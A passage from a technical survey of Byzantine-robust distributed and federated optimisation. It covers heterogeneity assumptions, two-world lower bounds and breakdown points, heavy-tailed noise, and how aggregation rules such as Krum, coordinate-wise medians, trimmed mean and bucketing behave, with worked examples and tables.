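| Differences in curvature | 12 | 1 | 412 |
| Uniform bound, valid only up to s = 10 | 206 | 0 | 206 |

The formula for B² can greatly exaggerate heterogeneity, because L_max/μ also measures how much the loss's curvature varies with direction. Suppose all workers have the same data, and the curvature of their shared loss is 1,000 times as large in the most curved direction as in the least curved. The gradients are identical, so G = B = 0, but the formula gives B² = 1,999. This value reflects only how hard the problem is to optimise, yet with it the guarantee would tolerate fewer than one Byzantine worker in 2,000.

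Comparing the workers' curvatures directly avoids this mistake. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) assumes that the honest losses have similar Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe curvature, and proves that (G, B)-dissimilarity follows. At x, a worker's gradient differs from the average by its gradient at x* plus the amount that the difference in curvature adds between x* and x. For quadratic losses with a μ-strongly convex F, this gives B² = 2Δ²/μ², where Δ² is the mean squared difference between the workers' Hessians and their average. Workers with identical data have Δ = 0, so B = 0. In the three-worker example, the curvatures 1, 1 and 4 give Δ² = 2 and B² = 1, as in the third row of the table.

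### Dispersion at a single point

For convex problems it can be enough to measure heterogeneity at the minimiser, as

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(x*)‖².

This number is finite whenever a minimiser exists, and it doesn't depend on how the gradients behave far from it. It is 6 for the three workers above and 0 for the two-worker regression. Allouah and colleagues combine their formula with a robust aggregation rule and show that the gap F(x_T) − F* eventually falls to at most 3κ/μ times this number if κ·(3L_max/μ − 1) ≤ 1. They believe this measure of heterogeneity can't be improved on in general, and note that it is also the natural one for distributed convex optimisation without Byzantine workers.

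The dispersion at x* can't replace the other assumptions, because training starts away from x*. Convexity, smoothness and the PL condition limit the gradients during training. A neural network may have many minima and other stationary points, with a different dispersion at each, so the result does not apply to it directly.

Another option is to bound the differences between honest gradients only at the starting point x₀. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* requires only that every honest gradient at x₀ lies within some distance ζ of the average. This holds for every problem if ζ is large enough, but ζ enters the convergence bound, so a large value weakens the guarantee. If every honest loss is smooth with constant L, the bound at x₀ can be extended to other points, because a worker's deviation from the average grows by at most 2L for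 each unit of distance from x₀.

### Tests on least-squares regression

Allouah and colleagues tested whether robust training works on a problem that the uniform bound excludes. They fitted a linear model to *mg*, a public regression dataset, with 7 honest workers and 3 Byzantine ones. Each honest worker held a single record, to make the data as different as possible. The server replaced each gradient with an average of its nearest neighbours, then combined the results with a trimmed mean. The loss included a small penalty on large parameters, and training ran for 40,000 rounds under each of four attacks, including "a little is enough". Training converged, although more slowly than without an attack.

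(G, B)-dissimilarity does hold for this problem, and Allouah and colleagues regard the experiment as a success that only their condition explains, but the explanation seems incomplete. With 3 of 10 workers Byzantine, a guarantee needs B² below 4/3. Their formula gives a B² this small only if L_max is less than 7/6 of μ. Apart from the penalty, the loss of a worker with one record curves only along that record's direction, so L_max/μ is unlikely to be this close to 1. A smaller B may be valid, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

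Allouah and colleagues also compared the measured loss with the guarantee based on dispersion at the minimiser, using 20 honest workers with one record each and between 1 and 19 Byzantine workers. For least squares, one can compute L and μ exactly from the data. The guarantee predicted the measured loss well when the Byzantine share was small. When more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, it exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it guaranteed no improvement. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof, but the theorem's condition also fails above that share. Since L_max is never smaller than μ, the condition requires κ ≤ ½, and even the best possible aggregation rule, with κ = f/(n − 2f), meets this only if at most a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

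### Estimating G and B

For most models nobody can calculate G and B exactly, because the condition must hold at every x. Allouah and colleagues estimate them for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on MNIST, with ten honest workers that each hold images of a single digit. They first train without Byzantine workers to find x*. Then they pick a distant point, where every parameter equals 10,000, and place 101 evenly spaced points on the line between x* and that point. At each of the 101 points they compute the variance of the honest gradients and the squared length of their average.

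The estimate of the uniform G² is the largest variance on the line. The estimate for (G, B)-dissimilarity comes from trying 100 values of B², finding for each one the smallest G² that satisfies the condition at all 101 points, and keeping the pair that gives the smallest error bound. The error bound based on the uniform G² was extremely large by comparison.

The size of this advantage depends partly on the arbitrary choice of the distant point. In the three-worker example, a line that ends 10 units from the minimum gives a uniform G² of 206, and one that ends 100 units away gives 20,006. The pair G² = 6 and B² = 0.5 is valid in both cases. Logistic regression has a finite uniform bound because the gradient of the loss on any one image has a limited length, but the bound may be too large to be useful.

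The estimates of G and B also have weaknesses. A single line covers almost none of the space, so the true constants may be larger, and an error bound computed from values that are too small guarantees nothing. The search considers only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, which is equivalent to assuming that the Byzantine share is at most 1/(2 + B²), so it can't detect when there are too many Byzantine workers for any guarantee. It also uses only the honest workers' gradients, which are available in a simulation but not to a server that doesn't know who is honest. Allouah and colleagues call the method a first heuristic.

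Experiments on neural networks can vary the data split instead of estimating constants. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, 25 workers train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and a single setting controls how unevenly the ten classes are spread among the honest workers. With eight Byzantine workers sending a negative multiple of the honest average, accuracy was 69.1 per cent for the most uneven split and 86.9 and 90.1 per cent for two less uneven ones. These results fit the theory that heterogeneity limits accuracy, but they don't test the constants in the theorem.

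### Distances in other norms

All the conditions so far use squared Euclidean distances, which don't suit some optimisers. Muon treats a neural-network layer's weights as a matrix and limits the largest singular value of each update, which is the largest factor by which the update can stretch any vector. The corresponding measure of a gradient's size is the dual norm, the sum of the gradient's singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has Euclidean length 5 but dual norm 7.

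*Byzantine-Robust Muon* therefore replaces (G, B)-dissimilarity with

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖_* ≤ B·‖∇F(x)‖_* + ζ for every x,

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. This averages the distances themselves instead of their squares, so one unusual worker counts for less. If nine workers deviate by 1 and a tenth by 10, the mean distance is 1.9, while the root of the mean square is 3.3. With Euclidean distances, any problem that satisfies (G, B)-dissimilarity also satisfies this condition, with the same B and with ζ = G. The noise bound σ² remains Euclidean, and the theorem converts it to the dual norm by multiplying σ by a constant. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, this constant is 32.

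The drawback is that the theorem for non-convex losses requires 4cδB < 1, where cδ is the aggregation rule's error relative to the average distance between honest vectors. The paper shows that in the worst case cδ is at least ½, however few Byzantine workers there are, so B must then be below ½. The two-worker regression needs B = 1, so it doesn't meet this condition unless x is bounded. For x between −R and R, one can lower B to 0.4 by setting ζ = 0.3R, which is 3 for R = 10 and 300 for R = 1,000. The paper notes that raising ζ to lower B isn't possible in general when x is unbounded.

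Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly in each round, solves part of this problem. If each round multiplies the parameters by 0.999 and then moves them by at most 0.01, a model that starts near zero stays within 10 of zero, whatever Byzantine workers send. The paper's theorem for this version has no upper limit on B, but it requires the loss to be star-convex. This means that between any point and the minimiser, the loss is never higher than a linear interpolation of its values at those two points.

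### Noise without a finite variance

The noise bound can also fail. Suppose the probability of a noise value larger than u falls in proportion to u^(−1.5). Very large values are rare, but they make the variance infinite, so no finite σ² can bound it. Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, cite evidence that such heavy-tailed noise is common in federated learning, especially when workers' data differ. In their tests of three existing robust methods on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with heavy-tailed noise than with ordinary noise. Robust aggregation alone cannot fully solve this problem, because it relies on most vectors being reliable, and heavy-tailed noise affects every honest worker.

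They replace the variance bound with

E‖gᵢ(x) − ∇Fᵢ(x)‖ʰ ≤ Mʰ for some h between 1 and 2.

For h = 2 this is the usual bound with M = σ. The noise in the example above satisfies it for any h below 1.5. In their algorithm, each honest worker shortens any gradient longer than a chosen cut-off before adding it to its momentum. The server aggregates the momentums and divides the result by its length, keeping only its direction. A low cut-off removes more noise but also distorts genuine large gradients, so the best cut-off depends on h and the number of rounds.

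With high probability, the average length of the gradient of F over T rounds is then at most of order

((1/n + √δ)/T)^((h − 1)/(3h − 2)) + √δ·G,

apart from logarithmic factors and provided that δ is not too close to one half. Heavier tails slow training down. To halve the first term, a run must be 16 times as long for h = 2, 32 times for h = 1.5 and 256 times for h = 1.2. The error floor √δ·G doesn't depend on h, so heavy tails do not raise it.

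Tao and colleagues keep the uniform bound on heterogeneity. Their noise assumption also requires E‖gᵢ(x)‖ʰ ≤ Mʰ for the gradients themselves, which implies that no worker's full gradient is ever longer than M. Their result allows much more extreme noise than earlier theorems, but it doesn't cover the two-worker regression, because worker 1's gradient x can be arbitrarily large.

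## The unavoidable error and the tolerable share of Byzantine workers

A limit on heterogeneity makes useful guarantees possible, but it cannot reduce the guaranteed error to zero. The earlier example of ten workers, at most two of them Byzantine, also shows the size of the remaining error.

### Two worlds with the same messages

If z = 4 in that example, workers 1 and 2 send x − 4 in every round and the other eight send x. Two situations, or worlds, could produce these messages.

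In world one, workers 9 and 10 are Byzantine and copy workers 3 to 8. The average honest gradient is (2(x − 4) + 6x)/8 = x − 1, so the honest loss is smallest at x = 1. In world two, workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine. Every honest worker then sends the gradient x, so the honest loss is smallest at x = 0.

In world one, two honest gradients lie 3 below their average and six lie 1 above it, so their variance is (2·9 + 6·1)/8 = 3. In world two the variance is zero. Both worlds satisfy the uniform bound with G² = 3, so any guarantee an algorithm has for this G² must hold in both.

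The server receives the same messages in both worlds, so it returns the same x. The squared gradient of the honest loss at x is (x − 1)² in world one and x² in world two. The table shows the results of different choices. The trimmed mean here drops the two largest and the two smallest values before averaging.

| Method | Model returned | Squared gradient in world one | Squared gradient in world two |
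|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Midpoint of the two minima | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No choice of x makes both numbers smaller than 0.25. Choosing at random doesn't help either. A server that flips a coin between 0 and 1 has an expected squared gradient of 0.5 in each world, which is worse than always returning the midpoint. (Plain averaging does tolerably well in this table only because workers 1 and 2 stick to a plausible story. They could send −1,000 instead.)

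The calculation works for any n and f. In world one, a share p = f/(n − f) of the honest workers sends x − z and the rest send x. Their average is x − pz and their variance is p(1 − p)z². The two minima are pz apart, so the squared gradient is at least p²z²/4 in one of the worlds. Setting G² = p(1 − p)z² and eliminating z gives

squared gradient ≥ ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G².

For n = 10, f = 2 and G² = 3 this is ¼ · 2/6 · 3 = 0.25, as in the example.

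The lower bound depends on the share of Byzantine workers, not their number, so it is the same for 200 in 1,000 as for two in ten. If one worker in 100 is Byzantine, the bound is about 0.0026·G², or a gradient about a twentieth as long as G. If 49 in 100 are Byzantine, it is about 6·G². At one half the denominator reaches zero, consistent with the earlier observation that a server can't choose between two equally large groups.

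The median and the trimmed mean have four times the unavoidable error in their worse world, and so does every rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ. By the definition of κ, such a rule must return the exact answer when all honest vectors are identical. It must therefore return x in world two, and also in world one, where it receives the same vectors. Its squared error in world one is then 1, a third of the variance. More generally, *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) states that no aggregation rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is ⅓ in this example.

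### Why more rounds, memory and larger batches do not help

When all honest workers have the same data, a server can identify Byzantine workers by watching them for long enough, because they send the rare value more often than chance would explain. In this example, watching for longer doesn't help, because workers 1 and 2 send x − 4 in every round in both worlds. Their momentums and the sums of everything they have sent are therefore also the same in both worlds.

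Larger batches would not help tell the worlds apart, because they reduce minibatch noise and the example has none. If the honest gradients were noisy, workers 1 and 2 could add noise from the same distribution to their messages in world two, and the worlds would still look alike.

The server could also depart from the basic protocol and ask for gradients at points of its choosing, or for second derivatives, but workers 1 and 2 would still answer as though their loss were ½(x − 4)². The lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues prove in their paper on heterogeneous data holds for any amount of computation, because the algorithm in their proof receives all n loss functions in full.

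*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error floor that has the same order for strongly convex and non-convex losses, so strong convexity does not remove the floor. The two-world example also shows this, since its losses are parabolas.

The server can tell the two worlds apart only if it has information from outside the messages, such as clean data or the knowledge that worker 1 is honest. Knowing that worker 5 is honest would not help, because worker 5 has the loss ½x² in both worlds.

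The Byzantine workers in world one follow the protocol as if they held ordinary data, and they do harm by making ordinary data look more common than it is. Karimireddy and colleagues use the same idea in an attack called mimic, in which all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker and so give its data too much weight.

### The bound of 2022

Karimireddy and colleagues use a slightly different pair of worlds. In the first, every worker is honest. A share δ of the workers has the loss (μ/2)x² − (G/√δ)x and the rest have (μ/2)x², so the average loss is smallest at x = √δ·G/μ. In the second, that same share δ is Byzantine, and the honest loss is smallest at x = 0. The variance of the honest gradients is (1 − δ)G² in the first world and zero in the second, so both worlds satisfy the uniform bound.

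Whatever the algorithm returns, in one of the worlds the squared gradient is at least δG²/4 and the loss is at least δG²/(8μ) above its minimum. (The paper has 4μ in place of 8μ, apparently because it drops the factor ½ in the parabola, but the order of the bound is the same.) In the published theorem, the bounds are of order δG² for the squared gradient and δG²/μ for the excess loss.

Protection against Byzantine workers can thus increase an algorithm's error even in a run without any. To perform well when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, the algorithm cannot give full weight to a fifth whose gradients are unusual, even if those workers are honest.

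For G² = 3 and two Byzantine workers out of ten, this bound on the squared gradient is 0.15, against 0.25 from the previous pair of worlds. The earlier pair is harder because Byzantine workers are active in both worlds. In world one they add two more ordinary-looking workers, which makes the honest minority look smaller. The gap between the two bounds grows with the Byzantine share δ. As δ approaches one half, δG²/4 approaches G²/8, whereas ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G² grows without limit. The order-δG² bound therefore describes the floor well when few workers are Byzantine, but it doesn't show the share at which guarantees stop.

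The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues rules out convergence to the exact minimum, but with one Byzantine worker in 100 and moderate heterogeneity, the unavoidable error may be too small to matter. They call the theorem a very strong negative result that might hinder real deployments, which seems too gloomy when the Byzantine share is small.

### When most honest workers have no opinion

So far the honest losses have had the same curvature. The condition with B > 0 also allows the curvature to differ, which makes the server's task much harder. Suppose a parameter x describes the effect of a treatment that only a few hospitals use. A hospital without treated patients has a loss that doesn't depend on x, so it always sends 0 for this parameter.

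Suppose workers 3 to 8 are hospitals of this kind, workers 1 and 2 send x − z, and workers 9 and 10 send x. If workers 9 and 10 are Byzantine, the honest loss is smallest at z, and if workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine, it is smallest at 0. The other six workers' gradients don't help the server tell which pair is Byzantine, so it must choose between two groups of equal size, even though only a fifth of all workers are Byzantine.

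The first of these worlds satisfies (G, B)-dissimilarity with G = 0 and B² = 3. The honest gradients are x − z twice and 0 six times. Their average is (x − z)/4 and their mean square is (x − z)²/4, so their variance is 3(x − z)²/16, three times the squared average. The second world gives the same constants. This holds for every z, so the two minima can be arbitrarily far apart and no finite error bound can hold. For z = 8, the server's output must be at least 4 away from one of the minima, and for z = 8,000, at least 4,000 away.

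The threshold follows from the same calculation with general n and f. If f of the n − f honest workers all send g and the others send 0, then

- the average is f·g/(n − f) and the mean square is f·g²/(n − f);
- the mean square is therefore (n − f)/f times the squared average;
- the variance is (n − f)/f − 1 = (n − 2f)/f times the squared average.

The condition permits this situation when B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently when f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). At or above that share, f Byzantine workers can match the only honest workers that provide any information. The breakdown point is therefore 1/(2 + B²). For B = 0 it is one half, because when G is also 0 the condition rules out honest workers that provide no information.

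### The full theorem

Allouah and colleagues prove the threshold and the error floor together. Let f be between 0 and n/2, let the honest loss F be L-smooth and μ-strongly convex with μ < L, and let the honest losses satisfy (G, B)-dissimilarity with G > 0. An algorithm can guarantee a loss within ε of the minimum on all such problems only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

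Their proof uses nearly flat losses, with a small curvature 1/K, where the hospital example has completely flat ones. It runs as follows:

1. The first f workers report the loss (α/2)(x − z)², the next n − 2f report x²/(2K), and the last f report (α/2)x². The last f are Byzantine in world one and the first f are Byzantine in world two.
2. The honest loss has the same curvature c = ((n − 2f)/K + fα)/(n − f) in both worlds. The minima lie D = fαz/((n − f)c) apart, so whatever the server returns, the loss in one world is at least cD²/8 above its minimum.
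3. Below the threshold, the proof sets α = μ(1 + B²) and 1/K = μ(1 − fB²/(n − 2f)), which makes c equal to μ. It then takes z as large as G allows, and the bound on ε follows.
4. At or above the threshold, K can be arbitrarily large. The proof lets ‖z‖² grow in proportion to K, and the error grows without limit.

For B = 0, step 3 gives α = 1/K = μ, and all losses have the same curvature as in the first example. As B² increases, the steep losses become steeper and the others flatter. When B² reaches (n − 2f)/f, the flatter losses have zero curvature, as in the hospital example.

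The case n = 10, f = 2, B² = 2, G² = 4 and μ = 1 lies between these extremes. The construction gives α = 3, K = 3 and z = 8/3. Two workers send 3x − 8, six send x/3 and two send 3x. The average honest gradient is x − 2 in world one and x in world two, so the minima are at x = 2 and x = 0. The best compromise is x = 1, where the squared gradient is 1 in both worlds. If B were 0 and G² were still 4, the bound would be ⅓.

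World one satisfies the condition. Its gradients have variance (4/3)(x − 3)², and the condition allows up to 4 + 2(x − 2)². The difference between the limit and the variance is (2/3)x², which is never negative and is zero at x = 0.

For non-convex losses, an algorithm looks for a small gradient instead of a minimum. Such an algorithm must also handle parabolas, and by the PL condition a loss gap of ε implies a squared gradient of at least 2με. The squared gradient is therefore at least

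¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

in the worst case. The table gives this bound for 100 workers.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine workers out of 100 | Squared gradient with 5 Byzantine workers | Squared gradient with 9 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.014·G² | 0.027·G² |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 | 0.016·G² | 0.035·G² |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9 | 0.025·G² | 0.225·G² |

With five Byzantine workers, raising B² from 0 to 8 less than doubles the unavoidable error. With nine, it multiplies the error by about eight, and with ten, no guarantee is possible when B² is 8. A moderate B is therefore a minor concern when few Byzantine workers are expected, but near the threshold a small mistake about B or f can make a guarantee worthless.

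Before this theorem, one half was the only known limit on the Byzantine share. Some proofs required a smaller share when B was large, but nobody had shown whether this was necessary or a weakness of the proofs. For instance, Karimireddy and colleagues assume that f/n is at most of order 1/B² in a result for the case G = 0. The theorem shows that some restriction of this kind is necessary, although their constants allow a far smaller share than the threshold does.

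*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* restates the limit with "at most" instead of "less than", and describes 1/(2 + B²) as an upper bound on the breakdown point that an algorithm can achieve. The strict version is more informative because no guarantee is possible even exactly at the threshold, as the hospital example shows with f/n = 1/5 and B² = 3.

The aggregation rule determines whether practical methods can reach this limit. Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent with a robust rule has a guarantee if κB² < 1. For the best conceivable coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), this condition becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the guaranteed upper bound on the squared gradient eventually falls to four times the lower bound. However, they know of no rule with that exact coefficient. If a rule's κ were twice as large, the guarantee for B² = 2 would hold only for Byzantine shares below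 one sixth, instead of one quarter.

The theorem covers every algorithm that gets information about the honest losses only from the workers, whereas Ruan et al. and Shi et al. also prove lower bounds that depend on the aggregation rule.

### A breakdown experiment on MNIST

Allouah and colleagues also tested experimentally whether training can break down when fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. Ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, trained a logistic regression model on a tenth of MNIST. They were joined by between one and nine Byzantine workers, which sent gradients with flipped signs. Training ran for 500 rounds with exact gradients, and the step size fell from 0.05 to 0.0004 in four stages.

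In each round, the server averaged nearest neighbours, as in the regression tests, and then applied the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, or Krum, which selects a single vector close to many others. With each of these four rules, training failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

With ten honest workers, the shares nearest to one quarter are 3/13, or 23 per cent, and 4/14, or 29 per cent, so the experiment can't locate the breakdown more precisely. The paper's main text reports failure above one quarter, whereas the appendix reports it even before one quarter.

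Allouah and colleagues present their theorem as the first formal justification of this observation. If the breakdown occurred at 1/(2 + B²), B² would have to be at least 1.5 and below about 2.3, because 3/13 must lie below the threshold and 4/14 must not. This range is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure B independently.

Logistic regression also has no single threshold, because more than one pair of constants can describe the same problem and the threshold depends on which pair is used. As mentioned earlier, this model also satisfies the uniform bound for some large G². With B = 0 and this G², the theorem allows guarantees for any share of Byzantine workers below one half, although the error floor may be too high for them to be useful.

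The failures may also be due to the methods themselves. All four used the same neighbour averaging, so their joint failure is weaker evidence than four unrelated failures would be. Their coefficients κ are also larger than the best conceivable one, which lowers the share of Byzantine workers at which their guarantees end. The experiment shows that current robust methods can fail with well under half the workers Byzantine when the data are very uneven, even under a simple attack, but it doesn't show that a better method would also fail there.

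### A worst case over many problems

The theorem shows that every algorithm does badly on some problem with the given constants, but not that every such problem is hard. Suppose nine honest workers have the loss ½x² and a tenth has 91·½x². The average curvature is 10, and the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 7.29, which gives a threshold of about 11 per cent. Adding four Byzantine workers makes them 29 per cent of the total.

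The median still finds the exact minimum. The server receives 14 numbers, and nine of them equal x. Whatever the other five are, the two middle numbers are both x, so the server always moves towards 0. The worst-case construction needs honest workers whose minimum differs from that of a silent majority, but here all honest workers have the same minimum.

The claim that no guarantee is possible also depends on allowing z to be arbitrarily large. If both the model and the workers' minima must lie between −R and R, then the variance in the hospital example is at most 0.75·R². The uniform bound holds with this value, and the unavoidable squared gradient in the worst case is R²/16, which is 6.25 for R = 10 and 62,500 for R = 1,000. Karimireddy and colleagues similarly note, about their own restriction on the Byzantine share, that one can always choose a smaller B and a larger G that are valid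 over a sufficiently large region. This replaces a hard limit on the number of Byzantine workers with a higher error floor.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* treats the threshold as sharp for the class of all (G, B)-dissimilar problems and examines what B is in one type of problem. In the linear version of this problem, each honest worker i has true parameters θᵢ and observes outcomes that depend linearly on the inputs, plus noise. Every honest worker's inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale. In each round, every worker draws a fresh batch of τ records.

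Under these assumptions, the expected losses all have the same curvature, and the workers' minima differ only because their θᵢ differ. The curvature each worker measures on a batch still varies by chance, and only this variation produces the term with B. The paper shows that B² is therefore of order 1/τ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Tolerating a Byzantine share of 40 per cent requires B² below ½, which can be achieved with larger batches. With a large enough batch, the guarantee extends to any share below one half for which the aggregation rule's κ is of order f/n.

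Larger batches do not remove the floor in this setting. As τ grows, the noise in the outcomes averages out, but a term of order κ times the mean squared distance between the θᵢ remains. This is expected from the first two-world example, where the curvatures were equal and only the minima differed.

The assumption about the inputs excludes the hospital example. A hospital that never uses the treatment has no variation in that input, so its loss is flat in x. Rescaling and recombining inputs can often make them uncorrelated and equally variable, but only if every input already varies. A larger batch does not help either, because the hospital has no treated patients to sample.

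## How aggregation rules cope with gradients that differ

The lower bounds hold even for the best conceivable method. The aggregation rules in common use often do much worse, and when honest workers' data differ, they can fail without any attack. Most comparisons include these four:

- Krum, from the 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, computes each vector's total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the smallest total.
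- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the received values, separately for each parameter.
- The trimmed mean discards the f largest and the f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all received vectors. With squared distances this point would be the plain average. Without the squares, a vector pulls equally hard from any distance, so a single huge one has little effect.

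All four rules work well if honest vectors cluster around one centre, because a vector in the middle of the group is then close to the honest average. Yin, Chen and colleagues analyse the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). They assume that all the data come from a single distribution, which makes such a cluster likely.

When the data differ, the honest gradients may not cluster around a common centre. Suppose three hospitals each treat a disease that the other two never see, and send the gradients (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Their average, (1, 1, 1), improves the model for all three diseases. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change. Krum returns one of the three gradients, which improves the model for only one disease. The geometric median equals the average here because the three vectors are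 symmetric, but it can fail just as badly in other cases.

### Failures without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple example in which workers alternately hold +1 and −1. If ten of 21 workers send +1 and eleven send −1, the average is about −0.05, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return −1. If one worker switched from −1 to +1, all three would return +1. In both cases the output reflects a narrow majority and ignores nearly half of the data.

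The trimmed mean does better in this example if it trims little. With f = 4 it averages seven values of −1 and six of +1, which gives −0.08. With f = 10 it keeps only the middle value, so it equals the median.

To test whether this happens in real training, Karimireddy and colleagues made the MNIST digits imbalanced, with 500 times as many images of the most common digit as of the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and divided them equally among 24 workers (20 according to the paper's main text), none of them Byzantine. About half of the workers therefore held only the most common digit. The coordinate-wise median reached 97.72 per cent accuracy when all workers had the same mix of data and 80.36 per cent when their data differed. Plain averaging reached 98.75 per cent on the differing data.

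A model can reach 80 per cent accuracy while recognising only a few digits, because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images, with each digit about half as common as the one before. A model that recognises only the two most common digits scores about 75 per cent, and one that recognises three scores about 87 per cent. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits.

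### Copying an honest worker

Byzantine workers can create such an imbalance even when the data are balanced. In the mimic attack, they all copy one honest worker. They first watch the honest vectors for about one pass through the data to find the direction in which these vectors vary most, then pick the worker whose vectors lie furthest along it.

When 5 Byzantine workers copy the vector of one of 20 honest workers, the target, plain averaging returns 80 per cent of the honest average plus 20 per cent of the target's vector. Its error is therefore only a fifth of the target's deviation from the honest average. Krum is affected more because it tends to select the target's vector or one of its copies, whose zero distance from one another lowers the summed distances that Krum minimises. If this happens in every round, the model is trained only on the target's data.

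The table shows accuracy on MNIST in per cent. The runs with the mimic attack used balanced digits and lasted 600 rounds instead of 4,500, which probably explains why even plain averaging on identical data reached only 93 per cent.

| Rule | No attack, identical data | No attack, differing data | Mimic, identical data | Mimic, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
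| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 |

The attack did little damage when honest workers had identical data, since a copied vector is then a good estimate of the average. When their data differed, all three robust rules did worse than plain averaging. Centred clipping did much better than these three, reaching 91.53 per cent.

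When Byzantine workers copy an honest worker's gradient, the server can't filter out the copies by their values, because any test that rejects a copy also rejects the original. The server could delete exact duplicates, but Byzantine workers could evade this by adding a little noise to each copy or by computing new gradients on data similar to the honest worker's. Deleting near-duplicates would also remove honest workers with similar data, even though the honest loss counts each of them separately.

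### The robustness coefficient

To compare rules for all possible attacks at once, Allouah and colleagues define the robustness coefficient κ in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule A has coefficient κ if, for all vectors v₁, …, vₙ and every set S of n − f workers,

‖A(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²,

where the sum runs over S and v̄ is the average of the vectors in S. The inequality must hold for every S because the server doesn't know which n − f workers are honest. A κ of 4 means that Byzantine workers can move the output at most two standard deviations away from the honest average. The error floor in the convergence theorems is proportional to κ.

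The table gives the values that Allouah and colleagues prove, where r = f/(n − 2f). Their version of Krum counts a slightly different number of neighbours than the original.

| Rule | Proven κ | n = 10, f = 2 | n = 100, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.67 | 0.062 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8.00 | 6.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 4.08 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 4.08 |
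| Lower limit for every rule | r | 0.33 | 0.010 |

The lower limit of 0.33 for n = 10 and f = 2 comes from the earlier two-world example, where every rule with a finite κ has a squared error of a third of the variance in one of the worlds.

When the Byzantine share is small, the trimmed mean's κ shrinks in proportion to it, but κ for Krum and both medians stays above a constant however few Byzantine workers there are. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, another 50 send +1, and one Byzantine worker sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the variance is 1, but Krum and both medians return 1, so their κ is at least 1. The lower limit on κ for n = 101 and f = 1 is 1/99, which corresponds to an error of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

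Krum and the two medians also gain little from additional workers. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that with few Byzantine workers, the guarantee for the trimmed mean improves with n, as it does for plain averaging, while their guarantees for Krum and the medians get worse. They suggest that this is because these rules do no averaging. Allouah and colleagues later showed that the guarantees need not get worse, since κ stays bounded as n grows if the Byzantine share is fixed below one half. However, a constant κ still means that honest workers' noise doesn't average out across workers.

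Most values in the table are only upper bounds. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule, and shows that some bounds researchers had considered tight are loose. For Krum with n = 10 and f = 2, it narrows the range for κ* from 0.33–8 to 1–7.8.

They also give the first bounds for MultiKrum, which practitioners often prefer to Krum. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the smallest Krum totals instead of returning only one. With m = n − f, its κ* is between 1.33 and 4.43 for n = 10 and f = 2, and between 0.04 and 1.33 for n = 100 and f = 1. The upper bound stays above 1 even when almost all workers are honest, so these bounds don't show whether MultiKrum shares the trimmed mean's advantage.

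### Bucketing

Two repairs keep the existing rules but first average some of the vectors with one another, so that the rule's inputs differ less. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which averages random groups of s vectors. Suppose four honest workers send −1, four send +1, and two Byzantine workers also send +1. The honest average is 0, but the median of the ten values is 1. Bucketing with s = 2 works as follows:

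1. The server shuffles the values, for example into −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1.
2. It divides them into five pairs and averages each pair, which gives 0, 1, −1, 0 and 1.
3. It applies the median to these five averages and gets 0, the correct answer.

In one shuffle out of 21, every pair contains two equal values, so the averages are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the median is still 1. All the other shuffles give a median of 0.

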